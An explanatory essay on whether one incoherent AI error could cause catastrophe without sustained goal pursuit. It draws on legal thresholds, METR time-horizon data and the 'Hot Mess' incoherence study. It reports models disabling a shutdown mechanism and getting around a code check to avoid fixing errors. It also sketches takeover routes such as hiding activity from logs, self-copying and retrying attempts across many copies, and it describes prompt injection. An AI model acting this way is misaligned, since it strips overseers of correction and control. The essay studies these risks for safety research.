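# Whether a single incoherent AI failure can be catastrophic without sustained goal pursuit

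## What is in dispute

Much of the AI safety writing on catastrophe concerns a system that competently pursues the wrong goal for a long time. AI systems also fail by doing something senseless that serves no goal, and researchers disagree about whether a single failure of this kind could be catastrophic. The answer affects which precautions make sense, since a good backup protects against a one-time error but does little against a system that is working to defeat its operators.

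An agent is an AI model with tools that let it run commands, edit files or make payments as well as write text. Tom's Hardware, in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, reported that an agent assigned to renumber pages deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes. The deletion appears to have served no one's purpose. By contrast, an agent trying to gain control of its surroundings might work for months, renting computing power under a false name, copying itself there, keeping its activity out of the logs its operators read, and persuading a few employees to widen its permissions. When one of these steps failed, it would find another way. Such a campaign would require many steps toward the same goal, whereas a single delete command can destroy a year of notes.

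### Incoherent failure, goal pursuit and attack

An *incoherent failure* is a wrong action that serves no stable goal of the system and that the system does not follow with further steps toward one. The lost lecture notes are an example. The term comes from research on how consistent AI errors are. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) contrast the systematic pursuit of unintended goals with "nonsensical actions that do not further any goal". They run a model many times on the same task and measure how much of its error varies from run to run. Their measure does not always match the definition above. If a model misreads the same date format every time, they would not score the error as incoherent, even though it serves no goal.

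*Sustained goal pursuit* means taking many actions over time to bring about one outcome, and correcting course when something goes wrong. In the standard illustration, retold in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023), the owner of a very powerful AI asks it to make as many paperclips as possible, and it overthrows human governments because that is the surest way to make more. Harmless pursuit also fits the definition, as when a coding agent spends a day on one bug, running the tests, reading the errors and trying again. Correction is the part that matters for safety. Someone who stops the page-numbering agent after its first deletion has probably stopped the harm, but a system in sustained pursuit of an outcome will try to get around the interruption.

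An *adversarial input* is an input chosen by a person or another system to make a model err. The best-known type for agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a website or a database. For example, an agent comparing hotel prices might read a page with a hidden line telling it to delete the user's bookings. If the agent treats that line as an instruction, it acts against the user. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, that such attacks are hard to defend against because they arrive through content that neither the user nor the developer controls.

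An attack of this type can cause an incoherent failure in a system that has no plan of its own. The attacker has the goal, the plan and the patience to carry it out, and needs only one wrong action from the model. Showing that the AI had no plan would therefore not show that nobody had one. These failures are also not random, because an attacker can try thousands of inputs in private, keep the one that works, and use it when the agent has access to something valuable. An attack falls outside this category if the injected text makes the agent work through a long series of steps for the attacker, adjusting as it goes. The agent is then pursuing a goal in a sustained way, even though the goal is the attacker's.

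### What counts as a catastrophe

People use the word "catastrophe" for at least three things, and a good part of the dispute comes from switching between them.

*Irreparable harm* is damage of any size that nobody can undo, such as one death or the loss of the only copy of a piece of work. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports the loss of months of editing. If no copy survives, that harm is irreparable, though few people outside the production would call it a catastrophe. *Mass harm* is many deaths or very large economic damage from one event, short of any permanent loss of human control. Some of the economic damage can be repaired, but the deaths cannot be undone. *Takeover* means that AI systems gain lasting control that humans cannot reverse. It is irreparable by definition, but it need not begin with mass casualties.

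California's Senate Bill 53 regulates developers of the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than one billion dollars in property damage or loss.

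New York's equivalent is the RAISE Act. Its first version set the threshold for "critical harms" at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least one billion dollars of damage, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text that replaced it, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopts California's thresholds and does not count a fall in share value as property damage. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both laws cover only "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, so they would not cover a smaller model running a chemical plant, whatever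 harm it caused.

Scale alone does not satisfy either definition. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

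It is unclear whether an incoherent failure could meet this test. If a model running part of a power grid unsupervised mistakenly cut off several hospitals and sixty patients died, the death toll would clear the threshold. But the model would not have helped anyone build a weapon, and it would be hard to call the mistake an evasion of control when no one had told the model to stop. The remaining clause is about crimes, and murder, extortion and theft generally require intent or something close to it, which a senseless mistake lacks. The wording fits deliberate wrongdoing better than accidents, though a lawyer could argue either way, particularly over what counts as a cyberattack, a term missing from the statutes' lists of definitions.

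In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislature names malfunctions, along with malicious use, as a source of catastrophic risk. Both laws also require developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model that causes even one death or bodily injury, a far lower threshold than mass harm. The statutes' figures give "mass harm" a definite size, but they cannot settle whether an error without a plan behind it could do harm on that scale.

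### The two positions

Sceptics argue that an incoherent AI would not get far in taking control from humanity, because its errors would point in different directions and undo one another's effects. A takeover would take a long time, and people would notice and respond. The system would have to hide its activity, keep to one aim through thousands of decisions and recover from every setback. Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, argues that the usual story about a misaligned superintelligence rests on an unstated assumption of "supercoherence", meaning behaviour much more consistent than that of any person or human institution. He doubts this assumption. He thinks a machine that coherently pursued a wrong goal would threaten human existence, but that the dangers from incoherence are closer to industrial accidents or misinformation. Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, likewise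 point out that the scenario in which an AI seizes power depends on its remaining a coherent optimizer over a long horizon. Barak and Edelman make a related argument about long-term planning.

Sohl-Dickstein also argues that incoherent systems give warning. A subtly misaligned but coherent system might cooperate until its goal conflicted with human interests. An incoherent one would misbehave visibly at every stage of its development, so its makers would know about the problem. This argument is persuasive for common errors, but much less so for an error that occurs once in ten million decisions, which may never appear in testing.

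None of these authors claims that incoherent failures are harmless. In a summary of their paper, Hägele and colleagues describe an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They present this as an industrial accident, in contrast to the coherent pursuit of a goal that nobody trained the AI to have. The example also fairly illustrates what the other side is worried about.

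The other side holds that one wrong action is enough if the system has enough power when it errs. The system would not need a plan to gain that power, because its operators may already have given it the reactor controls, the payment system or the administrator's password on the first day, for ordinary business reasons. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub makes a similar argument in reply to Sohl-Dickstein, that it is more fruitful to ask how much influence a system exerts on its environment than how coherent it is. However, Jakub worries about strong influence directed at an outcome that humans did not choose, which still assumes some sort of direction. Anyone arguing that a catastrophe could happen purely by accident must also show that influence without any direction can be just as destructive.

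The reply also applies to an advanced AI that fully shares human values and acts in humanity's interest. Such an AI might still cause a catastrophe if it can be tipped into erratic behaviour and enough depends on what it does. An anaesthetist who wishes every patient well can kill one by misreading a label. An AI may have more leverage, because a single model may run as many copies with the same weak spot, and its output may go straight into machinery or markets without anyone checking it. On this view, giving an AI the right goals and making it reliable under strange or hostile inputs are separate jobs. The argument is conditional and does not estimate how much leverage would be enough, which depends on the deployment.

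Both positions could be right, because the sceptics are mostly talking about takeover and their opponents mostly about irreparable or mass harm. Both sides accept that accidents can happen, but they disagree about whether one could cause mass harm in a system that people would actually build, with alarms, interlocks and human operators. A single incoherent action might also lead to takeover indirectly, if it switched off a safeguard and another system or a person then exploited the gap. That takeover would still need sustained goal pursuit, but not by the system that made the error.

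### Two kinds of malfunction

The most prominent official assessment, by Bengio and colleagues, also separates the two dangers. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and under malfunctions it has separate sections for "reliability challenges" and "loss of control". Reliability failures already happen, and include invented facts, faulty computer code and misleading medical advice. The documented harms include misdiagnoses, errors in legal briefs and financial losses. Agents raise the danger because they act directly, which leaves people fewer chances to intervene, and when several agents work together, an error can pass from one to another. The same section covers deliberate attacks such as prompt injection in a separate box.

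The same assessment defines loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This is slightly broader than takeover, since it includes cases where humans could still regain control. Such scenarios would require systems that can undermine oversight, tend to use that ability harmfully, and are deployed where they have the opportunity. The systems would probably also need to operate autonomously for a long time and carry out complex plans with many steps. The assessment therefore supports the sceptics on takeover.

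Reliability failures are not necessarily the minor category. Bengio and colleagues set no upper limit on the harm these failures can do, and they mention energy management and financial services among the settings where agents' reliability may matter most. In describing the opportunity for loss of control, they name three features of a deployment: how critical the connected systems are, what channels the AI has for affecting the world, and what it is permitted to do. Each feature affects the damage from a single mistake as much as it affects a deliberate plot's chance of success.

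In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions, so that only its average behaviour over long periods matters. A situation is high-stakes if one or a few decisions can do unacceptable harm before anyone can correct the system.

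## Does the catastrophe need a long plan?

However high the stakes, sceptics doubt that a single decision could give an AI lasting control. No one author states their argument in full. Assembled from several, it has five premises:

1. AI systems could gain lasting control over people only through a long series of actions, most of which would have to succeed.
2. A system will complete such a series only through sustained goal pursuit.
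3. An incoherent failure does not start such a pursuit, and a system prone to these failures is unlikely to finish a long plan.
4. People will notice failed attempts and stop them before one succeeds.
5. Anything bad enough to count as a catastrophe is either a takeover or needs a plan about as long.

Someone who accepts all five should conclude that an incoherent failure cannot be catastrophic. The first four are enough to conclude that such a failure would not cause a takeover.

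### What an attempted takeover would require

An AI that attempts a takeover because it expects control to further its goals must be able to make plans and act on them. It must also carry them out consistently enough to finish, which many people fail to do with their own plans. It must understand its situation well enough to see a route to takeover, and it must consider such routes when it looks for plans.

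To have a reason to attempt a takeover, an AI system must also have a goal for the world that extends far enough into the future for the takeover to happen and the new power to be useful. A system whose only goal is to deliver a parcel by noon has no reason to start a takeover that would last until next year. The necessary horizon depends on how fast a takeover could happen, but most plans for one would seem to require a long horizon.

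Even then, a takeover attempt has to look worthwhile to the system. If it were nearly certain to succeed by many routes, a slight preference for the outcome might be enough. With worse odds, it would have to weigh how bad failure would be for it, how well it could do without a takeover, and how strongly it objected to lying or hurting people along the way. A system that makes many mistakes is less likely to succeed, so if it knows about them, it has less reason to try.

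These conditions support the claim that takeover needs sustained goal pursuit, but partly by definition, because they cover only systems that choose to take over and leave out those that contribute to a takeover by mistake. They also don't require a plan for takeover from the start. An AI might at first seek only more computing power or protection against shutdown, and aim for full control much later.

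Developers are also working to meet several of the conditions. Companies want assistants that can run a week-long software project, which requires much of the planning ability and consistency described above. The long horizon is less certain, because training a system to raise a firm's profits over a year encourages it to pursue outcomes within that year, but not obviously over the next century.

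### Would planning far ahead help?

Some sceptics accept that an AI could plan over years but doubt that this would give it much of an advantage. They distinguish short-term goals, such as winning a chess game or writing a program to a specification, from long-term goals, such as raising a company's value over a decade. People can judge short-term work on its merits soon after the system produces it, but they need years to see whether a long-term strategy works. A system with short-term goals may still drive a car or trade shares, but it has no goal on the scale of seizing power.

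The sceptics argue that a long-term AI would have to compete against people helped by short-term AIs. They expect a firm run entirely by AI to have little edge over a rival run by a human with AI engineers and advisers, because extra intelligence helps less as the planning horizon grows. A sophisticated weather model beats a simple one over the next few days, but for a date months away neither does much better than the seasonal average. Running a company or a country may be similar, since so much depends on other people's unpredictable choices.

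Long tasks also make training harder. If a system receives a reward only after many actions, and any action may lead to a dead end, its chance of reaching the reward falls exponentially with the number of actions. The sceptics therefore expect developers to keep training powerful systems largely on short tasks. It is not obvious why a system that learns to do well on each task separately would acquire an aim that spans thousands of them.

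Critics reply that short-term training could still produce long-term goals. Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent for results measured after one day, and the agent learns to make the measurements look good while the product gets worse. The developer may respond by measuring after a month instead. Each such correction teaches the agent to produce results over a longer period. A long-term goal might also arise by accident, and a system with such a goal would have reason to score well in training, since good scores would keep the goal from being trained away. Many different long-term goals would then lead to good scores, so training might settle on one of them, though whether it would is an open empirical question.

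The comparison with weather is also weak because weather varies around a fairly stable average, while wealth and technology can keep growing. An AI could benefit from accumulating them without a detailed forecast of the distant future. The sceptics answer that simple methods already predict long-run trends about as well as anything can, and that the rest is noise. This is a fair defence of their claim about forecasting, but it does less to show that a more capable actor could not gather resources faster.

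An AI with no advantage in long-range strategy could also choose a short plan that relies on skills where it does have an advantage, such as breaking into computer networks. A takeover needs fewer actions if each one achieves more. This reply weakens the sceptics' first premise more than any other, but even a short plan would involve several coordinated steps toward one goal, which an incoherent failure does not produce.

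### Flaws that nobody triggers

A system can have serious flaws and go a long time without triggering them. Probably nobody's judgment would hold up against every possible deception, but most people have some idea of where they are weak and can avoid those situations, as a recovering gambler does by staying out of casinos. An AI might likewise be safe without behaving well on every possible input, if it does not seek out the inputs that would make it fail. Chatbots have many known weaknesses, yet users who are not trying to exploit them mostly don't notice them.

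The usual objection is that a capable planner does search for unusual inputs, even if it means no harm. It looks for the plan that scores best by some internal standard, and the highest scores may lie where that standard is wrong, much as a tax adviser paid a share of the savings will find the gaps in a tax code. Defenders answer that a reasonably reflective agent with good values would not want to use its planning ability against those values. Neither argument covers an outside attacker, who can supply the unusual inputs even if the agent never looks for them.

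*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives as a best guess that a moderately resourced adversary can exploit any current machine-learning system that does something non-trivial. As evidence, it describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version, so great overall skill evidently does not rule out blunders.

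Even so, FAR.AI holds that an aligned system with such weaknesses "would not necessarily pose a danger", especially if it could repair itself. FAR.AI worries mainly about helper systems, the models that developers use to train or check a main system. A main system that can fool its helpers may come out of training with goals its developers never wanted, so this danger also involves sustained goal pursuit.

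FAR.AI cautions that if even superintelligent systems stay exploitable, they might keep exploiting one another, which could lead to chaos, a standoff or some kind of treaty. It also counts robustness as solved even if an attacker can divert most of an AI's resources for a while, as long as the harm isn't permanent and the attacker eventually runs out of exploits. That standard is sensible for judging who ends up in control, but it would not be enough for a hospital, where diverting an AI's resources for an hour can kill someone.

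### How errors add up

The claim that an unreliable system will not finish a long plan depends on arithmetic. Much of the relevant data comes from METR, a nonprofit that gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and compares them with human experts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

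AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple model with a constant hazard rate fitted METR's early data about as well as the curve METR had used. In this model, the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far, stays the same throughout the task.

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *r*, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the task. The chance of getting through two steps is *r* × *r*, and the chance of getting through *n* steps is *rⁿ*. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the success rate. If λ is the hazard rate per minute of human working time, the chance of succeeding at a task of *t* minutes is

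S(t) = e^(−λt).

Setting this to one half gives T₅₀ = ln 2 / λ, which is the agent's half-life as well as its 50% time horizon. The formula then becomes

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T₅₀).

An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 0.4% of eight-hour tasks. The task length at which an agent succeeds with probability *p* is T₅₀ × ln *p* / ln 0.5, where T₅₀ is the half-life. That is about a third of the half-life for 80% reliability, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the early data, had a time horizon of 59 minutes at 50% reliability and 15 minutes at 80%. Ord's formula predicts 19 minutes at 80%, which is close given the noise.

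An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.66%, chance of completing a 500-step takeover plan. This is the sceptics' strongest numerical argument, and it already assumes that the agent is trying to complete the plan. A system with no goal would have a far smaller chance, because nothing would steer it through 500 suitable steps in a row.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. At 99.9% reliability per step, the same plan succeeds about 61% of the time. The model also assumes that the agent can't recover from a failed step. If the agent could recognise a failure and retry the step once without penalty, the step would fail only if both tries failed, which at 1% each happens once in 10,000 steps. The chance of completing all 500 steps would then rise from 0.66% to about 95%, so an agent's ability to correct its mistakes can matter more than how often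 it makes them.

Repeating the whole plan has a similar effect. Each attempt has only a 0.66% chance of success, but a developer may run thousands of copies of a model. With 2,000 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99343²⁰⁰⁰, or roughly one in 530,000. On average about 13 would succeed, and about 105 attempts would give even odds of at least one success. Low reliability protects people only if somebody notices the failures and stops further attempts.

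How well this works depends on the chance of detection. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and *d* the chance that people notice a failed attempt and end the whole effort. If attempts otherwise continue without limit, the chance that one succeeds before people intervene is p / (p + (1 − p)d). For the 500-step plan this gives:

| Chance that a failed attempt ends the effort | Chance that an attempt succeeds first |
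|---|---|
| 0.1% | 87% |
| 1% | 40% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

Sceptics can reasonably expect people to notice failed takeovers, since a half-finished attempt might leave behind stolen passwords, strange payments and confused employees. But an attempt that fails at the third step may look like an ordinary software fault. The table also rests on the assumption that the people who notice can stop every copy.

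Real attempts would not be fully independent either, which favours the sceptics. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks close to its horizon and failed every time on another third. If a plan includes a step that the model cannot do, all 2,000 copies will fail at it.

### Does the risk of failure fall along the way?

Ord has since given up the constant hazard rate. On 4 February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution. This adds one number, *k*, to the earlier formula:

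S(t) = (1/2)^((t/T₅₀)^k).

If *k* is 1, the hazard rate is constant. If it is below 1, the risk of failing at the next step falls as the task goes on, and if it is above 1, the risk rises. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model. They clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, with little change as models improved, and the estimate for humans was about 0.37. The difference has a large effect far from the 50% horizon:

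| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k ≈ 0.6) | Humans (k ≈ 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Long plans therefore look much more feasible than the constant-hazard model suggests, and short tasks look less safe. In the 500-step example, an agent that starts at 99% reliability but whose risk declines with *k* = 0.6 would finish about 66% of the time, a hundred times as often as before. This is only an illustration, because Hamilton fitted human working time and not steps in a plan, but it shows how much of the sceptics' case depends on a parameter that nobody knows well. Estimates of high-reliability horizons are just as uncertain. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord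 calls such horizons "deeply uncertain", and METR does not publish them, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short.

The curve may not even show that the risk declines. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that a plot of success against task length mixes up how risk changes during a task with how tasks differ from one another. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy for an agent, which gets through each hour of work with probability 90%, and that half are hard, with a probability of 10%. The agent will succeed at 50% of one-hour tasks. A single constant hazard rate would predict 25% for two-hour tasks, but the average of 0.9² and 0.1² is 41%. The risk within each task is constant, but it seems to fall with length because the successes on longer tasks come almost entirely from the easy group.

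Running the same task more than once helps separate the two effects. If the risk is constant within each task, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same kind. In the example, both probabilities are 41%. If agents succeed twice at the short task more often than once at the long one, the risk must be higher in the second hour than in the first.

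Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. No model showed clear evidence of a falling risk. In the older release, comparisons between runs from separate batches suggested a rising risk for the five strongest models. In the newer release, the evidence for a rising risk disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually been timed on.

The test relies on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, including that separate runs are independent and that longer tasks are no harder per unit of risk than shorter ones. A rising risk could mean that errors compound, or that tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people. The two are difficult to tell apart because METR never observes the same task at several lengths. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives a reason for caution about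 using human time to measure difficulty for AI. It reports that this difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Counting an agent's steps directly avoids some of these problems. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on artificial tasks in which each step depended on the one before. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell roughly as *rⁿ*. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by looking up each link in turn. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with sixteen.

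Average accuracy per step also fell, from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from an error. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard rate. But the averages seem to include steps taken after an agent had already gone wrong, so they may mostly reflect the failure to recover. The study is good evidence that errors can compound in this way. Its models, which included Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, were small or old by late 2026, though, so it is weak evidence of how fast errors compound in the best current systems.

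### How long a task current systems can finish

In its original analysis, METR found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months, as Ord reports. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, warns against taking the figure literally because METR had few very long tasks and had to guess how long a person would need for many of them.

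The model's chance of completing a long plan varies widely across that interval. If the hazard rate is constant and the horizon is 12 hours, the model would complete a task that takes an expert a working month, or about 160 hours, about once in 10,000 tries. The chance is about one in a billion at the lower end of the interval and 19% at the upper end. If the horizon is 12 hours but the risk declines with *k* = 0.6, the chance is nearly 4%. Newer models have appeared since then, and by May 2026 METR had begun to label all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its existing tasks.

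On 20 November 2026, METR published a new assessment by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

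Work inside AI companies also appears messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths from internal use at OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A takeover would probably be closer to the messy work than to METR's tests, most of which have clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. People would also resist a takeover, which doesn't happen in a software exercise. But METR points out that 1,000 separate one-hour problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because many workers can solve them in parallel. Parts of a takeover might divide up in the same way. If a thousand copies of an AI search for one weak password, only one has to succeed, and the errors of the other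 999 do little harm to the attempt unless somebody notices them.

The sceptics can therefore still cite a large gap between what current systems finish reliably and what a takeover would require. But they cannot treat the gap as permanent, because longer horizons and better error correction would both narrow it. The measurements are also too uncertain to establish how wide it is.

### Which catastrophes the argument covers

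The argument is strongest for takeover. A system that errs once and then stops would not gain lasting control, and one that errs often would have trouble completing a long plan against people who are watching for it. An isolated malfunction therefore probably would not end in takeover by itself. The risk from a capable system that pursues a goal imperfectly is harder to dismiss, particularly if the system can retry failed steps unnoticed or run as many copies.

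An AI too unreliable to complete a long plan can still cause irreparable harm, since one delete command can be enough. When the harm takes only one step, it doesn't depend on a series of steps all succeeding, and the AI's errors become the source of the danger. An error rate of 1% per action would ruin most 500-step plans, but it also means about five wrong actions in every 500.

An argument that takeover requires a long plan does not show that every catastrophe does, so ruling out mass harm needs a separate argument. People can stop a campaign of 500 steps at any point before the end, but if one command can release a chemical or cut the power to several hospitals, they may learn of the error only from its effects. Whether one command can do that depends on the equipment the AI controls and the safeguards around it, which have little to do with how long a plan the AI can complete.

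## Was an observed failure incoherent or goal-directed?

After an AI system causes damage, its operators need to know whether it made a mistake or was pursuing a goal, and the harmful action alone rarely shows which. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues imagine a coding agent that puts a bug in the program that monitors it. This looks like an attempt to escape oversight, but the agent might be confused.

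Whether a failure was incoherent or goal-directed affects which remedy will work. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate such failures, points out that a filter that holds destructive commands for human approval should be enough for a confused agent, but not for one that meant to disable the monitoring.

The essay lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more ordinary cause. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow shutdown. The behaviour disappeared once researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the problems.

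### Four checks

Operators can often classify a failure by checking four things, as long as they saved a full record of the run and a copy of the files the system was working on.

1. Does the failure recur? Run the system again from the same starting point, and again from just before the error. Thirty runs have a 79% chance of reproducing a failure that happens 5% of the time, but only a 0.3% chance of reproducing one that happens once in 10,000 runs.
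2. Does it go in the same direction? An agent that deletes a different folder each time is probably blundering. One that always deletes the monitoring code has some consistent reason for it, though the reason may be as dull as a misleading file name.
3. Do later steps build on it? Look for actions that use what the error produced, or that conceal it.
4. Does the system work around obstacles? If it met none, put one in its way in a copy of the environment, such as a refused permission, and see whether it gives up or tries another route.

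Follow-up steps and workarounds are better evidence of a goal than recurrence is, because a model can repeat an error without pursuing a goal. A model that always misreads the same date format won't try another way to enter the wrong date if someone blocks the entry.

If the checks do point to a goal, changing one detail at a time can help to show what the goal is. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an investigation in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic code check to a software library and then save its work. Old errors in the library made the check fail, and in 13% of runs the model got around the check and left the errors unfixed. It did this less often when the investigators reduced the number of old errors, which suggests that it was avoiding the work and had not misread the request. The investigators also let the model choose how widely a reviewer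 would look at its work. It never chose the narrow review more often after cheating, so they found no sign of a cover-up, though the model may have suspected a test.

The same essay calls a bad action a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent. Whether the failure was incoherent is a separate question, because an agent can pursue a goal for hours without recognising that it has broken a rule.

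Investigators can't fully repeat a run that involved live outside services, and several motives may fit the same behaviour. The techniques are also new. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper on the same problem, introduces six test environments where researchers can practise.

### Bias and variance

Checking whether errors recur in the same direction has a standard mathematical form. Suppose an AI model sets a pump that should deliver 50 millilitres of a drug, and its operators repeat the same task many times. The *bias* is the gap between the average dose and the correct one. The *variance* is the average squared distance of the individual doses from their own average. Together they make up the mean squared error:

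error = bias² + variance.

| Doses over repeated runs | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60 ml | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 40 ml and 60 ml equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 48 ml and 64 ml equally often | 36 | 64 | 100 | 64% |

All three pumps have the same error, but they need different repairs. Subtracting 10 ml from each dose would fix the pump that always gives 60 ml, but not the one that alternates between 40 and 60. Asking the model for several doses and averaging them before the pump runs would help with that one.

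### What the "Hot Mess" paper measured

Hägele and colleagues apply this split to language models. Their measure, *error-incoherence*, is in the last column of the table. They add up the variance over a set of questions and divide it by the total error, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

Since the answers to most of their tasks aren't quantities, they adapt the formula. On multiple-choice questions, the model gives a probability for each option. The bias is the distance between the correct answer and the model's average prediction, and the variance is the average distance between that prediction and the individual ones. On coding tasks, they record which tests the model's program passes. They take at least 30 samples per question from the same model, varying the randomness in its output and, for some tasks, the worked examples in the prompt.

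The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025 but are well behind the best systems of late 2026. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, repairing real software, and answering questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Sonnet 4 answered one of the AI-risk questions differently in nearly every sample.

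The researchers' most robust finding is that, on every type of task, a larger share of the errors came from variance as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain part of this. The researchers therefore split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although its accuracy was about the same.

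The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. In another experiment, small models were trained to imitate an algorithm that steps toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell much faster than variance as these models grew, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

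Averaging up to 32 answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. But the researchers note that averaging is hard with actions in the world, because such actions are often irreversible.

On this evidence, Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal. They make an exception for badly specified goals. If training rewards the wrong thing, a better model will pursue it more accurately, and bias could come to account for most of the error. They therefore want relatively more research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how developers score it.

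### Criticisms and replies

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay from February 2026, objects that the word "incoherence" suggests far more than the paper measured. If a model had a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, almost all of its error would be variance, so it would count as a "hot mess" even though it rarely made errors. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. Neither score would help judge whether a powerful system might pursue a goal that people oppose.

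One of the paper's authors accepted part of this and suggested that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. The author distinguished this from how many errors a model makes and from whether the errors within a single run are related, neither of which the paper studied. The second omission matters here because sustained goal pursuit happens within a run. If a model picked a different wrong goal each time and pursued it throughout the run, its errors would vary widely between runs, and it would score as highly incoherent. A commenter on the essay thought such a model unlikely, because whatever made it change goals between runs would probably also make it change goals partway through one. That is plausible, but the paper's data don't test it.

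The essay also disputes the abstract's emphasis on larger models sometimes being more incoherent, since in most of the experiments size made errors more consistent or had no effect. An author later replied that errors do become less consistent with greater intelligence in two of the three main comparisons. But one of those is the toy optimisation task and the other is a survey of people's opinions, so the evidence about size is weak. Hägele and colleagues have since edited their summary to describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

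Another commenter called the result for longer tasks trivial. They argued that models make more mistakes of every kind on harder problems, while there is no reason for deliberate misbehaviour to increase, so the share of error from variance has to go up. The comparison of long and short answers to the same question partly answers this objection because it holds difficulty constant.

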